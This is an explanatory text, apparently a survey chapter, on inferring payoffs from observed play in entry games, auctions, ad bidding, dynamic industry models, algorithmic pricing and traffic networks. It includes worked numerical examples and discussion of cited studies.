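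*Structural modeling of simultaneous discrete choice* (Chesher and Rosen, 2020) calls a model incomplete if it allows several outcomes for the same shocks, and incoherent if it allows none. The entry game would be incoherent in pure strategies if firm 2's entry raised firm 1's payoff by 1 while firm 1's entry lowered firm 2's by 1. With shocks of −0.5 for firm 1 and 0.5 for firm 2, firm 1 would want to enter only if firm 2 did, and firm 2 only if firm 1 did not, so no pair of entry decisions would be an equilibrium.

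Ordinary maximum likelihood requires one probability for each outcome, which an incomplete model does not provide. If the observer counts every market in which an outcome is an equilibrium, the four probabilities are 0.250, 0.025, 0.421 and 0.421, which sum to 1.117. To bring the total down to 1, the observer has to specify how often firms play each equilibrium in markets that have more than one, and the payoffs do not determine this.

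A wrong guess about how the firms divide the ambiguous markets distorts the estimated payoffs. Suppose firm 1 was established first everywhere and takes every ambiguous market. An observer who assumes a coin toss decides each one will estimate base profits of about 0.12 for firm 1 and −0.13 for firm 2, although their true base profits are equal.

### Counting entrants instead of naming them

Bresnahan and Reiss, and later Berry, avoided the problem by modelling only the number of entrants, which is the same in all of a market's equilibria. Every ambiguous market has exactly one entrant, so the number of entrants has a single probability distribution: none in 25% of markets, one in 72.5% and two in 2.5%. The payoffs can then be estimated by maximum likelihood as usual. If the firms have the same base profit $b$, the share of empty markets is $\Phi(-b)^2$ and the share with both firms is $\Phi(b-\delta)^2$,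 where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Setting these shares to 25% and 2.5% gives $b = 0$ and $\delta = 1$.

This method ignores which firms entered, so it reveals little about differences between them. It also requires knowing the sign of δ. If a rival's presence helps, as when neighbouring shops attract customers for each other, the ambiguous markets have either two entrants or none, much like the Stag-Hare game.

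The method also assumes pure strategies. The ambiguous markets also have a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm enters with a probability equal to its rival's shock. If firms always played this equilibrium in those markets, both would enter in 5.0% of all markets and neither in 28.4%. An observer counting entrants would then estimate δ at 0.68 instead of 1.

With three or more firms, the number of entrants is unique only if the firms affect one another in similar ways. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, describe a market that has room for one large firm or two small ones. Suppose, for instance, that each firm earns 1 if it is alone. The large firm loses 0.6 for each small firm that enters, and each small firm loses 0.2 if the other small firm enters and 2 if the large firm does. Entry by the large firm alone is an equilibrium, and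 so is entry by the two small firms.

### Markets where one firm has no real choice

*Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) gave conditions under which the payoffs of the two-firm game are point-identified without any assumption about equilibrium selection. The main condition is an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects one firm's profit but not the other's, such as the distance from a route to one airline's nearest hub.

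Suppose some routes are so far from firm 1's hub that its base profit there is −3. Firm 1 almost never enters these routes, so firm 2 decides as if it were alone. If firm 2 enters half of them, its base profit must be 0. On other routes, firm 1's base profit is 4, and it almost always enters. Firm 2 enters only 15.9% of those routes, which gives δ = 1. Ambiguous markets are rare at both extremes, so these estimates hardly depend on how the firms divide them.

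Real data may have few such routes. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) studies American and Southwest Airlines on 241 US routes from 2016 to 2019, using a model in which firms also look ahead. It concludes that the data contain too little clean variation in the rival's behaviour to measure precisely how the rival affects profits.

Tamer also found that an estimator that exploits the multiplicity of equilibria can be more precise than earlier methods. The original formula for this estimator's variance was wrong, and Tamer (2004), *Corrigendum on Incomplete Bivariate Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, corrects it.

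### Bounds and sets of estimates

When the data lack extreme cases, the observer can still use the bounds. For each outcome $y$ and candidate payoffs θ,

$$\Pr(y \text{ is the only equilibrium} \mid \theta) \;\le\; \Pr(y) \;\le\; \Pr(y \text{ is an equilibrium} \mid \theta).$$

The middle term comes from the data and the outer two from the model. The observer keeps every θ that satisfies these moment inequalities, which bound averages in the data without fixing their exact values.

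In markets where firm 1 was established first, the observer sees neither firm in 25%, both in 2.5%, firm 1 alone in 42.1% and firm 2 alone in 30.4%. If δ is the same for both firms, it must lie between about 0.96 and 1, but firm 1's base profit could exceed firm 2's by anything from 0 to about 0.49. The coin-toss estimate of about 0.26 is one point in this range. The data therefore measure competition well but can't show whether firm 1 is more profitable or merely gets the ambiguous markets.

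With more firms, Ciliberto and Tamer compute the bounds by simulation. They draw shocks for a market, list every combination of entrants and check which are equilibria. A draw with one equilibrium adds to both the lower and upper bounds on that combination's probability, while a draw with several adds only to the upper bound for each. They then penalise parameters by how far the observed shares fall outside the bounds, and report a region that contains the true parameters with 95% confidence.

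They applied this to 2,742 US airport pairs in the second quarter of 2001. The players were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers, so each market had 64 possible combinations of entrants. When they let the effect on rivals differ by airline, American's presence lowered a rival's profit by between 8.8 and 10.9 on the model's scale, and the small low-cost carriers' presence lowered it by between 14.6 and 19.6. At these estimates, 52% of markets had equilibria with different numbers of entrants, so a method that assumes every equilibrium in a market has the same number of entrants would not have worked.

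The assumption that competitive effects are identical also distorted other estimates. The estimated effect of distance on profit was between 4.4 and 7.0 with the assumption, but between 0.1 and 1.0 without it. Either way, the models were right in only about a third of markets, even though Ciliberto and Tamer count a prediction as correct if any of the equilibria matches the airlines observed in the market.

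Their bounds treat each outcome separately and don't fully use the fact that selection probabilities add up to one, so the resulting set can include payoffs that no selection rule could reconcile with the data. *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (2026) shows how to approximate the smallest valid set, called the sharp identified set, with finite linear programs. Its analysis of the two-firm game includes the mixed equilibrium. The analyst can also use further linear constraints to add assumptions about selection, such as treating the two firms symmetrically.

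A set of estimates can also be empty. If base profits are known to be zero and both firms enter in 2.5% of markets, δ must be 1. No selection rule can then make firm 1 the only entrant in 45% of markets, so if the data show that share, no value of δ fits. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) makes the general point that the analyst should reject the model when the sharp set is empty.

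These calculations all assume normal shocks. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) lets the analyst assume only that the observed outcome is a pure equilibrium and that the shocks' averages satisfy certain restrictions. These weaker assumptions generally leave a larger set of possible payoffs.

In a 2005 working paper, Ariel Pakes, Jack Porter, Kate Ho and Joy Ishii used a different kind of inequality, which doesn't require computing equilibria. A firm's choice should be at least as profitable, on average, as the alternatives. If an airline serves a route that adds 5 million dollars a year to its profit before fixed costs, its fixed cost there is probably below 5 million. If it passes up a route that would add 3 million, its fixed cost there is probably above 3 million. But averaging over only the routes an airline chose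 gives a biased estimate, because it chose them partly for reasons missing from the data.

*Carbon Regulation and Competition in the European Airline Industry* (2026) uses such comparisons to bound airlines' fixed costs. It considers what would happen if an airline dropped a direct service, changed its frequency, moved capacity to another route, entered an unserved market or altered its connecting flights. It then averages the comparisons within groups of markets of similar size. The method allows for several equilibria because an airline's choice should beat these alternatives in any equilibrium.

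### Estimating the selection rule

An analyst who wants single estimates can model how firms choose among equilibria. For example, the probability of equilibrium $e$ might be

$$\Pr(e) = \frac{\exp(\gamma \cdot z(e))}{\sum_{e'} \exp(\gamma \cdot z(e'))},$$

where $z(e)$ records features such as total profit or whether the firms randomise, and γ holds weights to estimate along with the payoffs. The model is then complete, and likelihood is available again. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, compute all the Nash equilibria of each game and propose estimators based on simulation. Identification again relies on exclusion restrictions and extreme cases.

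The two-firm game shows why. Let $s$ be the share of ambiguous markets that firm 1 gets. The game has four unknowns (the two base profits, δ and $s$) but only three independent equations, because the four outcome shares add up to one. If we learn from distant hubs that both base profits are 0 and δ is 1, then firm 1 is alone in a share $0.304 + 0.117s$ of all markets. If the observed share is 42.1%, $s = 1$.

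The estimated rule can itself be informative, for instance about whether established firms keep rivals out. But finding every equilibrium takes a lot of computation when there are many firms, and a misspecified rule biases the payoff estimates just as the coin toss did.

### Firms that know only their own shocks

Many analysts assume instead that each firm knows its own shock but not its rival's. A firm then responds to the probability that its rival enters, as in quantal response equilibrium (QRE). With normal shocks,

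$$p_1 = \Phi(b_1 - \delta p_2), \qquad p_2 = \Phi(b_2 - \delta p_1).$$

Analysts can estimate this model with the frequency method described earlier. They measure entry rates among similar markets, then solve $\Phi^{-1}(p_i) = b_i - \delta p_{-i}$ for the payoffs. As before, the markets pooled to measure each rate must all be in the same equilibrium.

Suppose both firms have a base profit of 2 and δ is 4. In one equilibrium firm 1 enters 97% of the time and firm 2 enters 3% of the time, and in another these rates are reversed. (There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both enter half the time.) Data from the first equilibrium alone give

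$$1.88 = b - 0.03\,\delta, \qquad -1.88 = b - 0.97\,\delta,$$

which correctly yields $b = 2$ and $\delta = 4$. Now suppose the pool mixes the first two equilibria in proportions of 80% and 20%. The average entry rates are 78% and 22%, and the same calculation gives $b = 1.4$ and $\delta = 2.8$. The error does not shrink as the sample grows.

The joint outcomes show a possible sign of several equilibria. If shocks are independent, firms in a single equilibrium enter independently, so with these averages both would enter in 17% of markets. In the mixed pool, both enter in only 3%. However, market conditions missing from the data can also make entry decisions correlated, so this pattern does not prove that the pool contains several equilibria.

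Dynamic models of entry need the same assumption. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) requires firms to play the same equilibrium in all markets that are in the same state. Such games can have several equilibria. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) typically finds two stable equilibria that mirror each other and an unstable symmetric one.

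Another option is to estimate payoffs and entry probabilities together. *Sequential algorithm for structural estimations with equilibrium constraints* (2026) writes the static entry game as a likelihood problem in which each market's entry probabilities are unknowns that must satisfy the equilibrium equations. These equations allow similar markets to be in different equilibria. But choosing the best-fitting equilibrium for each market from one observation unfairly favors payoffs that allow many equilibria.

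*Estimating Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information under Median Restrictions* (Tang, 2009) relaxes the assumption about shocks by restricting only their median and letting the rest of the distribution vary with market conditions. It again uses an exclusion restriction.

### When the observer does not know what firms know

The choice between these two information assumptions can matter more than the choice of estimator. In the earlier example, with base profits of 0 and δ = 1, each firm enters 36% of markets if it knows only its own shock. Both firms enter in 13% of markets, compared with 2.5% when they know each other's shocks. An observer who wrongly assumes that the firms know each other's shocks, and estimates a common base profit and δ, will get δ = 0, because the firms' decisions are independent and, in the assumed model, independence means that neither firm affects the other.

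*Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) assumes that each firm knows at least its own shock, but leaves open how much it knows about its rival's, from nothing to everything. To allow for all these cases, the paper uses Bayes correlated equilibrium, which extends correlated equilibrium to players with private information.

The mediator now knows both shocks and advises each firm to enter or stay out. With base profits of 0, a firm with shock $\varepsilon_i$ follows the advice if

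$$\Pr(\text{rival enters} \mid \text{advised to enter}, \varepsilon_i) \le \frac{\varepsilon_i}{\delta}, \qquad \Pr(\text{rival enters} \mid \text{advised to stay out}, \varepsilon_i) \ge \frac{\varepsilon_i}{\delta}.$$

A joint distribution of shocks and advice is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if it satisfies these conditions and the shocks have their assumed distribution. The mediator could reproduce any equilibrium, whatever the firms know, by telling each firm to do what it would have done anyway. Conversely, the advice can be treated as what a firm has learned about its rival. Bayes correlated equilibria therefore cover exactly the outcomes that some admissible information could produce. As with ordinary correlated equilibrium, the observer does not need a selection rule. Checking whether candidate payoffs fit the data is a tractable optimisation problem.

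The drawback is that more payoffs remain consistent with the data. In one of Magnolfi and Roncoroni's simulations, the bounds on competitive effects became about five to seven times narrower when each firm's own measured characteristics varied over a wider range, so the method works best with good data on what distinguishes firms.

They applied it to 484 grocery markets in northern and central Italy, with three players: cooperatives, independent Italian chains and French chains. They asked whether large shopping malls, which contain their own supermarkets, discourage other supermarkets from opening nearby. When they assumed that the chains know each other's shocks, they found that malls lowered profits for two of the three players. Without that assumption, the data did not determine the sign of the effect for any player. The data were also consistent with much stronger competition between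 the chains than the complete-information model allowed. When they assumed instead that each chain knew only its own shocks and that these were independent, the estimated competition was very weak or even had the wrong sign.

Bayes correlated equilibrium may allow too many outcomes for long-lived businesses. Suppose a firm enters with a shock of 0.5, expecting to be alone, and finds its rival there too. It loses 0.5 and would rather leave. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) studies outcomes in which no firm would want to change its decision after seeing what its rivals did, and finds that Bayes correlated equilibrium can be too permissive. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) instead models firms as choosing what to learn, at a cost.

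### Predictions with the payoffs already known

Predictions can remain ambiguous even when the payoffs are estimated perfectly. Suppose the observer knows that base profits are 0 and δ is 1, and a government offers each firm a subsidy of 0.5 for entering. In pure equilibria, the share of empty markets falls from 25% to 9.5%, and the share with both firms rises from 2.5% to 9.5%. But the share of ambiguous markets, where either firm could be the only entrant, grows from 11.7% to 14.7%, so firm 1 could be alone in 33.1% to 47.8% of all markets. If it had been taking every ambiguous market and now lost them all, the share of markets where it is alone would fall from 42.1% to 33.1% despite the subsidy.

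So the observer can predict exactly how many markets go unserved, but not who serves the rest. Ciliberto and Tamer's main policy result is a prediction about unserved markets. They simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love airport, on 93 routes. The probability that a route had no airline fell by about 0.64. This estimate does not depend on equilibrium selection, because in their estimates every airline's presence hurts its rivals. For Southwest, they could say only that it would serve at most about 47% of the new markets. They worried that the predicted changes were too large, though they noted that Southwest had added connecting service to 43 cities after a partial repeal in 2006.

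The later paper *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, 2021) estimates entry and prices together. It finds that ignoring airlines' choice of routes biases estimates of how strongly passengers respond to prices.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) gives a general way to report this uncertainty. The analyst draws payoffs, finds every equilibrium of the new game and allows them to occur in any proportions. If these equilibria include the mixed equilibrium of the subsidised game, even the number of entrants becomes uncertain, and both firms could enter in between 9.5% and 13.2% of markets.

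The analyst can sometimes get a single prediction by assuming that firms select equilibria in the same way after the change. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) shows when existing data are enough to make this prediction. If some markets already have conditions equivalent to a subsidy of 0.5, the analyst can use their entry rates to predict entry elsewhere under the subsidy, without estimating payoffs. This fails if no existing market has conditions like the new ones, or if the policy changes how firms coordinate.

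Magnolfi and Roncoroni were also uncertain about the chains' information when they predicted what would happen if eight small Italian markets lost their malls. Under complete information, the model predicted more markets with at least two competing chains. Under weak assumptions about information, the number of chains could rise or fall. When they also assumed that the chains' information would stay the same after the malls closed, the predicted range for the average number of chains shifted downwards, the opposite of what complete information suggested. Fixing the payoffs at their best-fitting values shrank the ranges by only 30 to 40% on average, so most of the uncertainty would have remained even with exact payoffs.

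## Auctions and markets that change over time

An auction bid is an amount of money, and under the right assumptions researchers can infer a single value from it, whereas a firm's yes-or-no decision to enter a market is often consistent with a wide range of payoffs. In *Empirical Perspectives on Auctions*, Hortaçsu and Perrigne (2021) survey applications to timber, oil and gas leases, procurement, electricity and internet advertising.

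### From a bid to a value

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose there are $n$ bidders, each knows what the item is worth to it, and these values are independent draws from one distribution. Let $G(b)$ be the share of bids below $b$ and $g(b)$ the density of bids there. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ beats all its rivals with probability $G(b)^{n-1}$, so its expected payoff is $(v-b)\,G(b)^{n-1}$. A higher bid wins more often but earns less from each win. At the best bid the two effects cancel, which gives

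$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}.$$

*Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed that the observer can therefore recover the distribution of values from the bids and the number of bidders, without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. *Structural Models of Auctions*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the last term as a markup that is large where bids are sparse and approaches zero as the number of bidders grows.

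Two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 provide a simple check of the formula. If the rival bids half its value, its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so a bid of $b$ wins with probability $2b$. The expected payoff $(v-b)\,2b$ is highest at $b = v/2$, so bidding half is an equilibrium. To recover values from these bids, we substitute $G(b) = 2b$ and $g(b) = 2$ into the formula, which gives $v = 2b$, so a bid of 0.30 implies a value of 0.60.

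Guerre and colleagues estimate $G$ and $g$ from the bids, compute a value for each bid, and then estimate the density of those values. The estimate of $g$ is the least reliable part, because densities are hard to estimate. If the analyst estimates $g$ as 1.6 instead of 2, the bid of 0.30 appears to come from a value of 0.675. The result also depends on how much the analyst smooths the data. Luo and Wan (2016), in *Integrated-Quantile-Based Estimation for First-Price Auction Models*, avoid that choice with an estimator that has no tuning parameter, though halving its error takes about eight times as much data.

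Auctions lack two of the ambiguities that affect other games. Payoffs are in money, which fixes their scale, and the model assumes that the payoff from losing is zero. That assumption can be wrong. The formula recovers how much better winning is than losing, so if a bidder would lose $c$ whenever a rival won, perhaps because the rival would use the licence to compete with it, the formula would return $v + c$ instead of $v$.

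### When the formula goes wrong

Risk-averse bidders bid more, to make winning more likely. Suppose the two bidders care about the square root of their profit. They then bid two-thirds of their value, and an analyst who doubles each bid overstates every value by a third. The analyst can't detect this error from the two-bidder data alone, because risk-neutral bidders with values between 0 and 4/3 would bid the same way. Data from auctions with three bidders would help. The same people would bid 80% of their value in those auctions, and the risk-neutral formula for three bidders would overstate values by only 20%. If the number of bidders is unrelated to the item's worth, the two sets of auctions should give the same values, so the mismatch shows that something is wrong with the analysis.

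In a common-value auction, such as one for an oil lease, the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, so careful bidders lower their bids, and lower them further when they have more rivals. *Empirical Models of Auctions* (Athey and Haile, 2006) discusses tests by Philip Haile, Han Hong and Matthew Shum that distinguish common values from private ones by checking whether inferred values fall as the number of bidders rises. Risk aversion produced the same pattern in the example above, so an analyst has to rule out one explanation before settling on the other.

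Collusion reduces the number of real rivals a bidder faces. Suppose two of three bidders collude, and one of them submits only a token bid. The other colluder faces one real rival, and if that rival's bids are spread evenly upwards from zero, the colluder's markup equals its bid. An analyst who assumes two independent rivals infers half that markup. A bid of 0.40 then seems to come from a value of 0.60, when the true value is 0.80.

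The most common problem is probably that auctions differ in ways the bidders can see and the analyst cannot. Suppose half the tracts in a timber sale are poor, with values uniform between 0 and 1, and half are good, with values uniform between 1 and 2. On a good tract, a bidder with a value of 1.40 bids 1.20 against one rival. An analyst who pools all the tracts finds a bid distribution of $G = 0.7$ and a density of $g = 1$ at that bid, and infers a value of $1.20 + G/g = 1.90$. The estimate is too high because the pooled data include the low bids on poor tracts, which the bidder knew no rival would make on a good one.

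The remedy is to look only at auctions where the bidder made a similar bid:

$$v = b + \frac{G(b \mid b)}{g(b \mid b)},$$

where $G(\cdot \mid b)$ is the distribution of the highest rival bid when the bidder itself bids $b$. For the good tract this gives $1.20 + 0.4/2 = 1.40$, which is right. It works perfectly here because a bid of 1.20 reveals that the tract is good, and less well if bids on the two kinds of tract overlap. Tong Li, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong derived this version in 2002 for bidders whose private values are correlated.

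### Not knowing what the bidders know

Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, derive the same conditional formula from a different starting point. They let bidders have any extra information about their rivals, as Magnolfi and Roncoroni did for supermarkets, and claim that the formula still recovers each bidder's value when values are independent and private and bids are continuous. Their derivation has a gap, because it assumes that a bidder's bid reflects everything it has learned about its rivals. A bidder may bid 0.30 because its value is 0.60 and it has heard nothing about its rival, or because its value is 0.40 and it has heard that the rival is keen. The formula then returns a weighted average of the two values. It recovers individual values if a higher value always means a higher bid, which the paper assumes when it extends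 the result to correlated values.

Their more general method does not need this assumption. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the different values for each possible set of bids. The requirement that no bidder would gain by changing its bid is linear in these unknowns, so a linear program can check whether a distribution of values fits the data. Another program bounds what a different auction format would have earned, without working out what the bidders knew.

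The bounds are sometimes tight. Suppose two bidders compete for an item of common value and the highest bid is always 5. The average value must then be exactly 5. If it were lower, the bidders would lose money on average. If it were higher, at least one bidder loses some of the time and would do better by always bidding slightly more than 5.

Estimates from real data are less precise. Tamer and colleagues used 584 auctions of offshore oil tracts with two bidders each, where the average bid was $991 an acre. They assumed that values follow a normal distribution cut off at zero and at $40,000, a maximum they chose. The mean of that distribution, before the cut, could be anywhere from zero to about $4,000 an acre, and its standard deviation anywhere from near zero to $6,000. They call this region small, but they are comparing it with the $40,000 maximum.

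### Bidders who are still learning

The assumption so far, that every bidder is in equilibrium, is hard to believe for search advertising, where an auction runs for each search and the competition changes daily. Search engines generally rank advertisers by their bid multiplied by a quality score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks its ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its position.

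Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that an advertiser learns well enough to have little regret, compared with the best single bid it could have used throughout. This is the fixed deviation defined earlier, so the advertiser may change its bids as often as it likes and need not predict its rivals correctly. For each alternative bid $b'$, the analyst replays the auctions and calculates the average change in clicks, $\Delta P(b')$, and in cost, $\Delta C(b')$. If a click is worth $v$ and the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then

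$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } b'.$$

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $100. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, and a lower one 80 clicks for $70. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth at most $2, because otherwise the advertiser should have bought the extra 20 clicks for $40. A click must also be worth at least $1.50, because otherwise the advertiser should have given up 20 clicks to save $30. Allowing $5 of regret a day widens the range to $1.25–$2.25. If the lower bid would have cost only $50, no value per click is consistent with zero regret. The smallest regret that works is then $5 a day, with a click worth $2.25.

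The result is a convex set of pairs, each containing a value and a regret level. With enough data, the analyst can estimate this set almost as fast as equilibrium methods estimate a single value.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing search engine for a week, choosing advertisers in one industry that changed their bids often, some of them several times an hour. For each listing, meaning one ad and its keyword, they picked the value that required the least regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. Advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred values on average. About 30% of listings needed almost no regret. In the rest, the shortfall was spread fairly evenly up to 40% of the best fixed bid's earnings. (The paper concludes that half of the listings had reached a stable state, which does not match its own 30%.)

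Nobody knows what a click was worth to these advertisers, so the 60% is hard to check. The true value also may not be the one with the least regret. An advertiser that starts with low bids and raises them slowly will appear to value clicks less than it does. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested the approach on 120 bidders whose values the experimenters had set. The least-regret value was unique for all but one bidder. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from equilibrium methods, although bidders with low values tended to bid too much.

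To predict future bids, an analyst also needs to know how the bidder learns. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) estimates the bidder's value and learning rule together. On Bing data, its method predicted bids about as well as standard time-series methods in stable conditions and significantly better when conditions shifted, which is when knowing payoffs ought to help. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) also models the bidder's learning algorithm, and its method works for any auction format. With this approach, a wrong guess about the algorithm can distort the estimated values.

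### Firms that plan ahead

A cement maker deciding whether to build a kiln must consider what it will earn over the next thirty years, which depends on what its rivals build. This is a Markov game, and solving it for every trial set of payoffs would take far too long. In 2007 Patrick Bajari, Lanier Benkard and Jonathan Levin published a two-step method for estimating the payoffs without solving the game.

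The first step estimates from the data what firms do in each state, such as how often they expand when demand is high and rivals are small, and how the state then changes. The second step uses these estimates to simulate many possible futures, once with every firm following its estimated policy and once with a single firm $i$ following some other policy. If profits are weighted sums of measurements, with unknown weights θ, then firm $i$'s value is $W_i \cdot \theta$, where $W_i$ holds the discounted totals of the measurements. The observed policy $\sigma_i$ should be at least as good as any alternative $\sigma_i'$:

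$$\big[W_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) - W_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i})\big] \cdot \theta \ge 0.$$

The simulations do not depend on θ, so the analyst runs them once and then looks for the weights that violate these inequalities least.

For example, suppose a firm's observed policy earns $100 million in discounted revenue and involves a discounted total of 0.8 expansions. Never expanding would earn $80 million, so an expansion costs at most $25 million. Expanding sooner would earn $104 million with 1.0 expansions, so an expansion costs at least $20 million. Testing more alternatives can narrow the range. The first step is the weak point because if firms rarely visit some state, the analyst estimates their behavior there poorly, and the error carries over into every simulated future. The markets that the analyst pools must also all be in the same equilibrium, as in the entry games of the previous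 section.

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* searches for the most profitable deviation instead of using a fixed list. In simulated markets where buyers treated goods as substitutes and only their budgets were unknown, it recovered the true parameters every time. When the buyers' tastes were also unknown, it recovered the true parameters in only 12% of markets, even though the players could gain almost nothing by deviating under its estimates, so a good fit did not mean the estimates were correct. The paper also models Spanish electricity prices as a game between resellers and consumers, and reports half the squared error of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. However, according to the paper, both models were trained on data up to December 2018 and tested on data from January 2018 onward, so a third of the test period was also in the training data.

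### An iteration that can make things worse

Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed another way to deal with a noisy first step, also in 2007. Their nested pseudo-likelihood method starts with payoffs estimated by the frequency method described earlier. It then calculates how firms with these payoffs would respond to the observed frequencies, takes the responses as the firms' new beliefs about each other, estimates the payoffs again, and repeats. If the beliefs and payoffs stop changing, they are consistent with each other, and the payoff estimate is often more precise than the first one.

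But it can converge to the wrong answer. Suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters earns 1, minus δ if its rival also enters, minus a private cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each firm then enters with probability $1 - \delta p$, where $p$ is the probability that its rival enters. If δ is 2, there is an equilibrium in which each firm enters a third of the time. Suppose the firms play this equilibrium, but by chance firm 1 enters in 35% of the sample and firm 2 in 31.7%.

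The first estimate of δ is 1.995, which is very close to the true value. The next three are 1.96, 1.85 and 1.59, and the estimates end up at 1. A firm that expects its rival to enter one percentage point less often enters two points more often, so each round roughly doubles the small gap between the firms' estimated entry rates. These rates eventually reach 80% for one firm and 20% for the other, although in the data the firms enter about equally often.

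Martin Pesendorfer and Philipp Schmidt-Dengler used a similar example to point out this problem in 2010. More data does not solve it, because some chance difference between the firms nearly always remains. In this example, the last round fits the data much worse than the first, so an analyst who compared the likelihoods would at least notice that something had gone wrong.

### What clean air rules cost the cement industry

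Stephen Ryan used the two-step method of Bajari, Benkard and Levin in a 2012 study of American cement makers. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act imposed new requirements on their plants. Engineers' estimates of compliance costs are the usual measure of what such a rule costs, but Ryan also wanted to include the rule's effects on which firms enter the industry and how much they build. He estimated the costs of producing cement, changing capacity, and entering and leaving the industry, and allowed them to differ before and after 1990.

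The main change was a significant rise in the sunk cost of entry, which a firm cannot get back if it leaves. Because nobody observes this cost directly, Ryan inferred it by comparing how often firms enter with how much a new plant would earn in the simulated futures. Higher entry costs lead to fewer plants and higher prices, and Ryan estimated the resulting combined loss to buyers and producers at $810 million to $3.2 billion.

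An engineering estimate misses the harm to buyers from weaker competition. It also shows existing firms losing because of their compliance costs, whereas in Ryan's model they gain because the rule keeps new rivals out. A regulator who knew this would be less surprised if established firms did not fight such a rule, and might look for one that costs new plants less. Ryan's estimate depends on nothing else having made entry harder around 1990, since the model would count the effect of any other barrier as an effect of the amendments.

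### When algorithms set the prices

Inferring firms' costs from their prices requires an assumption about how the firms compete, and pricing algorithms make the usual assumption less reliable. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms in simulated markets learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish each other for undercutting, without being instructed to do either.

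Suppose two firms each have a cost of 0.20 per unit, and each sells $1 - p + 0.5p'$ units when it charges $p$ and its rival charges $p'$. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both charge 0.80. If their pricing algorithms learn to maximise joint profit, both charge 1.10. An analyst who sees 1.10 and assumes a Nash equilibrium will infer a cost of 0.65 and conclude that the firms are competitive and have high costs.

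Assuming only that the firms have low regret doesn't help. At the true cost, each firm could have earned about an eighth more by charging 0.875 while its rival stayed at 1.10. But at a cost of 0.65, charging 1.10 has no regret, so the least-regret method also chooses 0.65. This method treats the rival's past prices as fixed, so it ignores the punishment that undercutting would have brought.

Regulators face the same problem if they audit algorithms by their regret. Jason Hartline and colleagues, who proposed such an audit, acknowledged in 2025 that a seller could pass it by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. They suggest limiting the test to costs that are reasonable for the industry. In the example, a regulator who knew from the firms' accounts that a unit could cost at most 0.30 would find that no permitted cost makes a price of 1.10 free of regret.

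## Traffic networks and other games with continuous actions

Traffic engineers rarely know which driver took which route, but they often know how many cars used each road. With thousands of drivers, these flows can take practically any value, so traffic is a game with continuous actions. Markets where firms set prices or quantities are also games of this kind. In traffic, the unknown payoff is usually a delay function, which gives the travel time on a road for each level of flow.

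### Two roads between two towns

Traffic is in Wardrop equilibrium if every route in use between two places takes equally long and no unused route is faster. John Wardrop described this condition in 1952. It is a Nash equilibrium among so many drivers that no single one affects the travel times, unlike in the routing game described earlier, which has only a few drivers.

Suppose two roads connect two towns, and 6,000 cars an hour take road 1 while 4,000 take road 2. If delays are linear, road $i$ takes $a_i + b_i x_i$ minutes when it carries $x_i$ thousand cars. Both roads are in use, so they take equally long:

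$$a_1 + 6b_1 = a_2 + 4b_2.$$

This is one equation in four unknowns. On a busier day the flows are 7 and 6, which gives $a_1 + 7b_1 = a_2 + 6b_2$. Together the two equations imply $b_1 = 2b_2$ and $a_2 - a_1 = 8b_2$. A third day with flows of 8 and 8 adds no information, because its equation follows from the other two. The flows therefore never determine the unit of time or any delay common to both roads.

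Engineers can often determine both from the roads' lengths and speed limits. If the empty roads take 10 and 18 minutes, then $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = 1$, and every trip on the first day takes 22 minutes.

A planner who could assign drivers to roads would send 4,670 cars along road 1 and 5,330 along road 2. Total travel time would fall from 220,000 minutes to about 214,700. The ratio of these totals, here 1.025, is the price of anarchy, which measures the loss from letting drivers choose for themselves. A toll on road 1 equivalent to 4 minutes of travel time would produce this split.

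The planner could find this split from the flows alone, but not the price of anarchy. If the roads instead took 0 and 8 minutes when empty, the same flows would be in equilibrium and the same split would be best, but the price of anarchy would be 1.047.

### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

A city has far too many routes to write an equation for each pair. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, instead use a single condition, called a variational inequality:

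$$f(x^*) \cdot (x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every feasible } x.$$

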